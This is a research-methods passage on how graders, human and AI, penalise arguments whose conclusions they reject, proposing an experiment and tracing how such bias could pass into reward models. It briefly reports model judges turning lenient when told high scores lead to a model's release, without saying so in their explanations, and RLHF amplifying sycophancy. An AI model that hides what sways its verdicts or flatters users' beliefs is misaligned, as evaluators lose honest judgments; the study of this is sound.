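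### Whether rubrics help

A rubric leaves the conclusion visible but directs the grader's attention to particular qualities. The best-known evidence that this reduces bias comes from David Quinn's experiment with the stories about Connor and Dashawn, described in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. The 1,549 teachers first used a seven-point scale with no criteria, and their ratings favoured Connor by 4.7 percentage points. They then used a four-level rubric about how well the writer recounted an event, and about 37% of the ratings for each version were in the top two levels.

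The rubric may not fully explain the smaller gap. Every teacher used it after already judging the story, and it had fewer levels, which could hide small differences. Each gap also has a margin of error of nearly five points, so a gap of two or three points might have remained with the rubric.

Jackson (2016), in *The Influence of Implicit and Explicit Gender Bias on Grading*, concluded the opposite, that a rubric amplified the effect of implicit bias on a woman's marks. Her evidence for this is weak. Participants marked an essay about computers, which some believed a woman had written and others believed a man had. Across all graders, the woman's average was 3.1 percentage points below the man's with the rubric and 3.5 points below without it. Jackson's conclusion depends on the graders who more strongly associated men with science. They marked the woman 9.1 points lower than the man with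 the rubric and 6.8 points lower without it. Fewer than 20 of these graders marked each version of the essay, so the difference between those gaps could easily be chance. The clearer effect was that graders with the rubric gave everybody marks about eight points lower, with no clear change in how they treated men and women.

Neither experiment is a good guide to how a rubric would affect the grading of arguments with unwelcome conclusions. Race has nothing to do with how well a child recounts an event, so a teacher who follows Quinn's rubric has no reason to think about the name. A philosophy rubric usually includes the truth of the premises, and a grader can have fair reasons to judge those partly by the conclusion they support. Specific criteria might still keep bias out of the marks for validity, clarity and answers to objections, which would fit Koehler's finding that prior beliefs affected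 broad judgments more than specific ones. But the mark for the premises would still be open to bias, and a grader who had learned to keep her opinion of the conclusion out of the other marks might let it all affect that one.

### What blind graders cannot judge

A grader who can't see the conclusion can't tell whether it matters. The *Registered Reports Guidelines* accept this drawback and rule out decisions based on the importance or novelty of the results. Scientific referees can at least see whether the question is important. But in philosophy, an argument is often important because ordinary premises lead to a surprising conclusion, and a grader who sees only the premises will miss that.

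Originality is just as hard to judge. The argument about brells has the same form as many others, so a grader can't tell whether the writer found a new reason to doubt morality or copied one from a textbook. A blind grader will also miss an essay that claims too much, such as one that gives good reasons to think some lies are harmless and concludes that lying is never wrong.

The most serious drawback of hiding the conclusion is that an absurd conclusion can help a grader find a bad premise. "No reasons for acting apply to everyone, whatever they want" may seem reasonable to a grader who thinks of catching a train, which people have a reason to do only if they want to travel. If she learns that the premise is used to argue that torture isn't wrong, she might notice that a torturer seems to have a reason to stop even if he enjoys torturing people. That is a real objection to the premise, and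 she might never have thought of it without seeing the conclusion. Graders who can't see the conclusion will therefore tend to be too generous to arguments whose false premises look harmless.

Blinding could even work against unpopular views. One researcher quoted in *The perceived feasibility of methods to reduce publication bias* feared that journals using two-stage review would accept "safe bets" and avoid "long shots". The editors of the political science special issue disagreed about whether results-free review would discourage ambitious theories. An editor who must commit to a philosophy paper before seeing its conclusion might likewise prefer a modest topic where no answer would be embarrassing.

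A grader can avoid most of these losses by giving two marks, one before seeing the conclusion and one after. The second mark can reflect importance, originality and any flaw that the conclusion revealed. If an argument gets 70 and then 45, the grader should explain the 25-mark drop. If her only explanation is that the conclusion can't be true, a reader who is less sure of that can use the first mark.

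## A worked experiment on unpopular philosophical conclusions

Nobody has yet run the study proposed here. It would measure how many marks philosophers and model graders take off an argument because they reject its conclusion, which this report calls the conclusion penalty. The closest precedent is Tobia's experiment, which used one pair of arguments about God, included only about ten atheists, and asked for religious beliefs in the same survey as the ratings. The new study would use 24 topics and about 520 philosophers, and would record their views weeks before they graded any arguments.

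Three things vary from essay to essay:

- The grader accepts or rejects the conclusion.
- The reasoning is intact or contains a planted flaw.
- The conclusion is visible, or invented words hide what the essay is about.

Each philosopher marks four essays, each on a different topic. She accepts the conclusions of two and rejects the conclusions of the other two. In each pair, one conclusion is visible and the other is hidden. Half of all the essays contain a flaw, and which essays are flawed rotates from grader to grader.

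Researchers can't assign beliefs about philosophy, so they randomly assign the essays instead. A coin toss decides whether a grader who thinks time travel is possible reads the essay for it or the essay against it. Because chance determines whether she reads a conclusion she rejects, differences between believers and disbelievers can't explain a gap in the marks.

The grader marks each essay's reasoning out of 100, based on how well the stated reasons would support the conclusion if they were all true. This is the main mark, and the only one hidden essays get. For visible essays, the grader also rates each premise and gives an overall mark.

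The planted flaw has two purposes. Lai and colleagues describe model judges that overrate correct conclusions with flawed reasoning and underrate incorrect conclusions with valid logic, and intact essays alone could reveal only the second mistake. The flaw also tests whether a grader can judge reasoning at all, since a model that gave every essay 70 would look perfectly fair if all the essays were sound. When Pate and colleagues showed models arguments that the original experimenters had made strong or weak, the models' ratings did not reliably reflect the difference.

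### Choosing topics

Most of the topics should divide philosophers, so that each essay has plenty of graders on both sides. The 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers includes many such topics.

| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is aesthetic value objective? | Objective, 43.5% | Subjective, 40.6% |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | Yes, 38.4% | No, 41.9% |
| Does judging an act wrong always bring some motivation to avoid it? | Yes, 41.0% | No, 39.3% |
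| Would you survive if a machine destroyed your body and rebuilt it from new matter? | Survive, 35.2% | Die, 40.1% |

For most of their questions that came with records of human answers, Radharapu and colleagues required the more popular answer to have at most 70% of the total. At least two dozen questions in the survey pass this test if we count only the philosophers who chose one of the two main answers. Some of these questions are still unsuitable. Philosophers split 44.9% to 41.3% on immortality, for example, but the question was whether they would choose it for themselves, and someone who would choose it need not think that anyone who refuses is mistaken.

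The study should measure the penalty on divided topics first, because very unpopular conclusions have few sympathetic graders. Only 5.3% of the surveyed philosophers accept or lean toward moral error theory, so a sample of 520 would include about 28 of them. A second stage could add error theory, scepticism and similar views, and test whether the penalty matches the one predicted from the divided topics for graders who are equally sure that a conclusion is false.

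### Writing matched essays

Each essay expands a short argument to about 600 words, with one example, one objection and one reply. The table shows the arguments for a pair of essays about time travel.

| Line | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| First premise, intact | If time travel were impossible, every story about it would contain a contradiction. | If time travel were possible, a traveller could kill her own grandfather before he had any children. |
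| First premise, flawed | If time travel were possible, some stories about it would contain no contradiction. | If time travel were impossible, nobody could kill her own grandfather before he had any children. |
| Second premise | Some stories about it contain no contradiction. | Nobody could kill her own grandfather before he had any children. |
| Conclusion | Therefore time travel is possible. | Therefore time travel is impossible. |

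The intact arguments are valid, while both flawed ones have the invalid form "if p then q; q; therefore p". For example, if people can travel to the past but always fail to kill their grandfathers, both premises of the flawed argument against time travel are true and its conclusion is false. The flawed first premises are easier to believe than the intact ones, which may help to disguise the mistake, but this is true of both flawed arguments.

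Two writers, one from each side of a topic, should each write both essays, giving two pairs, because in Carro and colleagues' study models' arguments for views they rejected were rated higher than their arguments for views they held. An editor should then put all four essays into the same plain style. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves have a distinctive style and are almost always strong, so a model could score well on their collection by recognising the style.

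Careless construction can ruin a test in other ways. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that they withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark for model judges, which listed the correct candidate first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. Likewise, if the flawed essays were always shorter, a grader could detect them by length. Before the study begins, researchers should check that crude rules such as "prefer the longer essay" can't separate intact essays from flawed ones.

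### Confirming the match

Six judges, three from each side of the question, rate the premises one at a time and then the essays. They take no other part in the study. If judges also penalise conclusions they reject, the biases of the two sides should roughly cancel out.

Cooper and colleagues tried a similar procedure on 52 critiques. Up to six raters scored each critique without seeing one another's scores, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings. They were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, so a panel of strangers might agree less.

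Even a careful panel can't guarantee that two essays are closely matched in quality. If each judge's ratings contain random noise of one standard deviation, six judges could easily rate them as equal when one is better by half a standard deviation, which is more than the penalty the study is designed to detect.

Divided topics solve most of this problem with human graders. If the essay for time travel is better, graders who accept its conclusion and graders who reject it should both give it higher marks, so the difference in quality won't be mistaken for a penalty against the conclusion. But a single model usually has one view on each topic, so it always accepts one essay's conclusion and rejects the other's. For models, the experiment has to rely on the hidden versions, which show how the same model marks the same reasoning when it can't identify the subject.

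### Recording each grader's view

Bourget and Chalmers told respondents that they would keep the answers for possible follow-up surveys, so some views might already be available with permission. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points, which they take as a sign that philosophers rarely change their minds. But these are net changes, so the total would stay the same if twenty people became theists and twenty others stopped being theists.

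A new questionnaire is safer. At least four weeks before the marking, each philosopher would answer 60 questions about philosophy, including the 24 relevant to the experiment, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Undecided philosophers should also take part, as a neutral comparison group.

Researchers can ask a model for its view in separate requests, so that asking doesn't affect its grading. They can ask five times and then reword the question, as Carro and colleagues did. They should also ask both with and without a neutral option, because in Radharapu and colleagues' early trials, GPT-4o often chose a side when the question did not mention a neutral answer. Researchers should count a model as rejecting a conclusion only if it does so consistently under both versions.

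### The statistical model

The mark that a grader gives an essay for reasoning is:

mark = a + b₁F + b₂D + b₃V + b₄FD + b₅FV + b₆DV + b₇FDV + g + t + (g′ + t′)DV + noise

F is ½ for a flawed essay and −½ for an intact one. D is 1 if the grader disbelieves the conclusion, V is 1 if the conclusion is visible, and each is 0 otherwise. The term g is the grader's general leniency, and t is how well essays on the topic do overall. The terms g′ and t′ let the penalty differ between graders and between topics. Researchers can add a term for each text to allow for imperfect matching.

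| Effect | What it measures |
|---|---|
| b₁, flaw | Change in the mark caused by the flaw when the conclusion is hidden |
| b₂, disbelief | Gap between rejected and accepted conclusions when hidden, which should be about zero |
| b₃, visibility | Effect of seeing a conclusion the grader accepts, including any relief from invented words |
| b₄, flaw and disbelief | Whether the flaw costs more in rejected essays when hidden, which it should not |
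| b₅, flaw and visibility | Whether the flaw costs more or less once the grader sees a conclusion she accepts |
| b₆, disbelief and visibility | The conclusion penalty, as a negative number averaged over intact and flawed essays |
| b₇, all three | Whether a visible flaw costs more or less in rejected essays than in accepted ones |

Suppose intact hidden essays average 70 and flawed ones average 50. The next table gives invented averages for visible essays under five patterns.

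| Pattern | Accepted, intact | Accepted, flawed | Rejected, intact | Rejected, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Shifted threshold | 70 | 50 | 67 | 47 |
| Lost sensitivity for rejected conclusions | 70 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Lost sensitivity for accepted conclusions | 70 | 62 | 70 | 50 |
| Rational doubt about a premise | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |

With a shifted threshold, rejected essays lose the same three marks whether or not they contain a flaw, and the flaw still lowers the mark by 20. With lost sensitivity, the flaw lowers the mark by less than it should for essays on one side. In the fourth row, rejected essays average six marks less than accepted ones, but the whole gap comes from flaws that graders missed in essays they agreed with. Researchers should therefore check b₇ before interpreting b₆ as a penalty.

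The marks for reasoning are the same in the first and last rows, but under rational doubt, graders give lower ratings to the premises of essays they reject. This pattern shows that they doubt the premises, but judging whether that doubt is reasonable requires reading their objections.

A finding of "no bias" requires that the flaw lower marks and that the margin of error be small enough to exclude a penalty that matters. Sensitivity also depends on how much the marks vary. If marks for rejected essays vary more, a 20-point gap separates good reasoning from bad less reliably. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) provides a precedent for this part of the analysis. It kept the image, question and answer the same, varied the explanation, and used signal detection theory to separate shifts in the model judges' threshold from changes in their ability to tell answers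 apart.

### How large a penalty matters

Suppose two essays are equally good and each mark contains independent noise with a standard deviation of one unit, say ten marks. A grader takes 0.3 units, or three marks, off the essay with the unpopular conclusion. The difference between the two marks has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, so the unpopular essay's chance of getting the higher mark is:

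Φ(−0.3 / √2) = Φ(−0.21) ≈ 0.42

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. A 42% chance is not much worse than an even one, but arguments often go through several rounds of selection. A seminar paper might have to be selected for a conference, then a journal, an anthology and a reading list.

Each round multiplies the ratio of unpopular to popular arguments by 0.416/0.584, or about 0.71. If half the arguments support the unpopular view at the start, its share falls to 42%, 34%, 27%, 20% and about 15% over five rounds, although its arguments were just as good.

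This calculation assumes that every comparison pairs an unpopular argument with an equally good popular one. If editors paired arguments at random, many comparisons would be between two arguments on the same side, and the share would fall only to about 30%. The calculation also assumes that no new arguments enter and that nobody improves an old one. A writer who made her essay 0.3 units better would restore even odds.

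The calculation also assumes that the grader in every round rejects the unpopular conclusion. If half the graders accepted it, the penalties would cancel out on average. If 95% rejected it and 5% accepted it, the average disadvantage would be 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.05), or 0.27. A bias against conclusions the grader disbelieves therefore becomes a bias against unpopular views, because most graders reject them.

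Averaging the marks of more graders makes things worse if they share the bias. With four graders per essay, the noise halves but the penalty stays at 0.3, and the unpopular essay's chance of winning falls to 34%.

No sharp line separates harmless penalties from harmful ones. Even a penalty of 0.1 would cut the share to 36% after five rounds. A target of 0.3 is a compromise between the penalties that matter and those researchers have the resources to detect.

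### What the penalty means for training

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which learns to score responses from many comparisons in which graders chose the better of two. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that one response beats another are e raised to the difference between their rewards. If essays for the unpopular view win 41.6% of comparisons with equally good opposing essays, their odds of winning are about 0.71, or e^(−0.34), so the reward model learns to score them 0.34 lower.

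In the idealised form of training that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training multiplies the model's probability of giving each response by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Training therefore multiplies the odds that the model argues for the unpopular side by 0.71^β. When β is 5, the result is the same as five rounds of selection, and a model that defended the unpopular view half the time before training defends it about 15% of the time afterwards. A model that started at 5% would end at about 1%.

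Since the essays were equally good, the model would have learned the graders' opinions and nothing about the quality of the arguments. In real training, reward models learn from limited data, and differences in quality between essays can outweigh a small penalty for an unpopular conclusion.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, specifically agreement with a user's factual mistakes. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and had public reward models score them. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then generated several new answers to each question and picked the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. This supports the claim that selection magnifies a small tilt in the rewards. It doesn't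 show that graders' philosophical beliefs cause such a tilt, though Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour responses that match their own beliefs.

Their analysis also shows that developers should audit comparisons between one side and the other, because only those can create a gap in reward between the two sides. In the simple case above, adding 0.34 to the reward of every essay for the unpopular side would correct the bias, but a developer would need a reliable way to tell which side a response was on.

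### How many graders and topics

For a comparison of two marks, the number of independent pairs needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (√2)² / 0.3² ≈ 174

Using 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real penalty of 0.3. This sample size would be enough to compare only the visible essays. The full design also subtracts the gap between hidden essays, so each comparison uses four marks instead of two. That doubles the variance, so the experiment needs about 350 graders, each giving four marks.

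Those figures assume that the penalty is the same on every topic. More likely, philosophers are harsher on some conclusions than on others. If the penalty varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.3, the squared standard error of the average penalty is about:

0.3² / number of topics + 4 / number of graders

To have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.3, researchers need this to be no more than 0.0115.

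| Topics | Graders needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | No number is enough |
| 8 | About 17,000 |
| 12 | About 1,000 |
| 24 | About 520 |
| 40 | About 430 |

Extra graders reduce only the second part of the sum. With six topics, a million graders would show precisely how philosophers treat those six conclusions but leave unclear how they treat unpopular conclusions in general. Variation between graders matters much less than variation between topics because the study already has hundreds of graders. Once there are a few dozen topics, more graders become worth paying for again.

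Changes in sensitivity are harder to detect because each comparison requires eight marks. With 520 graders, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.5 units, or five marks, in how much the flaw lowers the score. Detecting a difference of 0.3 units would require well over a thousand graders.

A model can mark thousands of essays cheaply, so the number of topics is an even tighter limit. Asking the same model to mark the same essay a hundred times reduces only the noise in that one result. Using ten models may not provide ten independent graders either. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that models from one company share training data and methods, and two of their four claims no longer held when they grouped 25 model judges by company. Researchers studying one particular model can ignore this overlap, but they can't then generalise to models as a whole.

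### Threats specific to model graders

Models may recognise a famous argument and repeat the usual verdict on it. The grandfather argument in the example will have appeared many times in any current model's training data, and a model that remembers the valid version might miss the planted flaw. The essays should therefore use new cases that have never been online. Researchers can also ask the model, in a separate request, for each argument's source and the standard objections to it, then compare the penalty for arguments it recognises with the penalty for those it doesn't. Deliberately including a few famous arguments would show how much recognition matters.

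A model may also mark differently if a request looks like a test for bias. Two opposing essays in one request would make the test obvious, so each essay needs its own request, worded as a teacher might write it. To measure any remaining effect, researchers can have the model mark the same essays with an ordinary request, with a note that the study is about bias, and with a note that the marks will decide a prize.

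Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, used a similar method to test whether model judges react to what is at stake. They had three models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe, and varied one sentence about the consequences. The largest shift occurred when DeepSeek-R1 was told that high scores would lead to the evaluated model's release, which lowered the share of borderline responses it called unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3%. Overall, 58 of 72 comparisons showed more leniency or no change. This count overstates the evidence for leniency because it includes comparisons with no change, and many of the comparisons share the same baseline. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 written explanations.

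The last threat is the wording of the instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, 20 times each, and found that the majority verdict changed on several of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues separated this effect from ordinary inconsistency by giving each judge the same instruction twice and a reworded one twice. Rewording reduced agreement more than repetition did, and the loss was about three times as large when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 as when they chose between two answers. Essay marks are also ratings, so they may be especially sensitive to rewording.

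As a control, researchers should write five versions of the marking instructions, use every version with every essay, and send each request twice. A version that raises all the marks equally leaves the penalty unchanged, because the penalty is a difference between marks. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that written reasoning greatly reduced the effect of plausibility on syllogisms, so researchers should also run the study with and without it. They should report the penalty separately for each version of the instructions. If it appeared under only one of the five, a school could remove it by changing the instructions.
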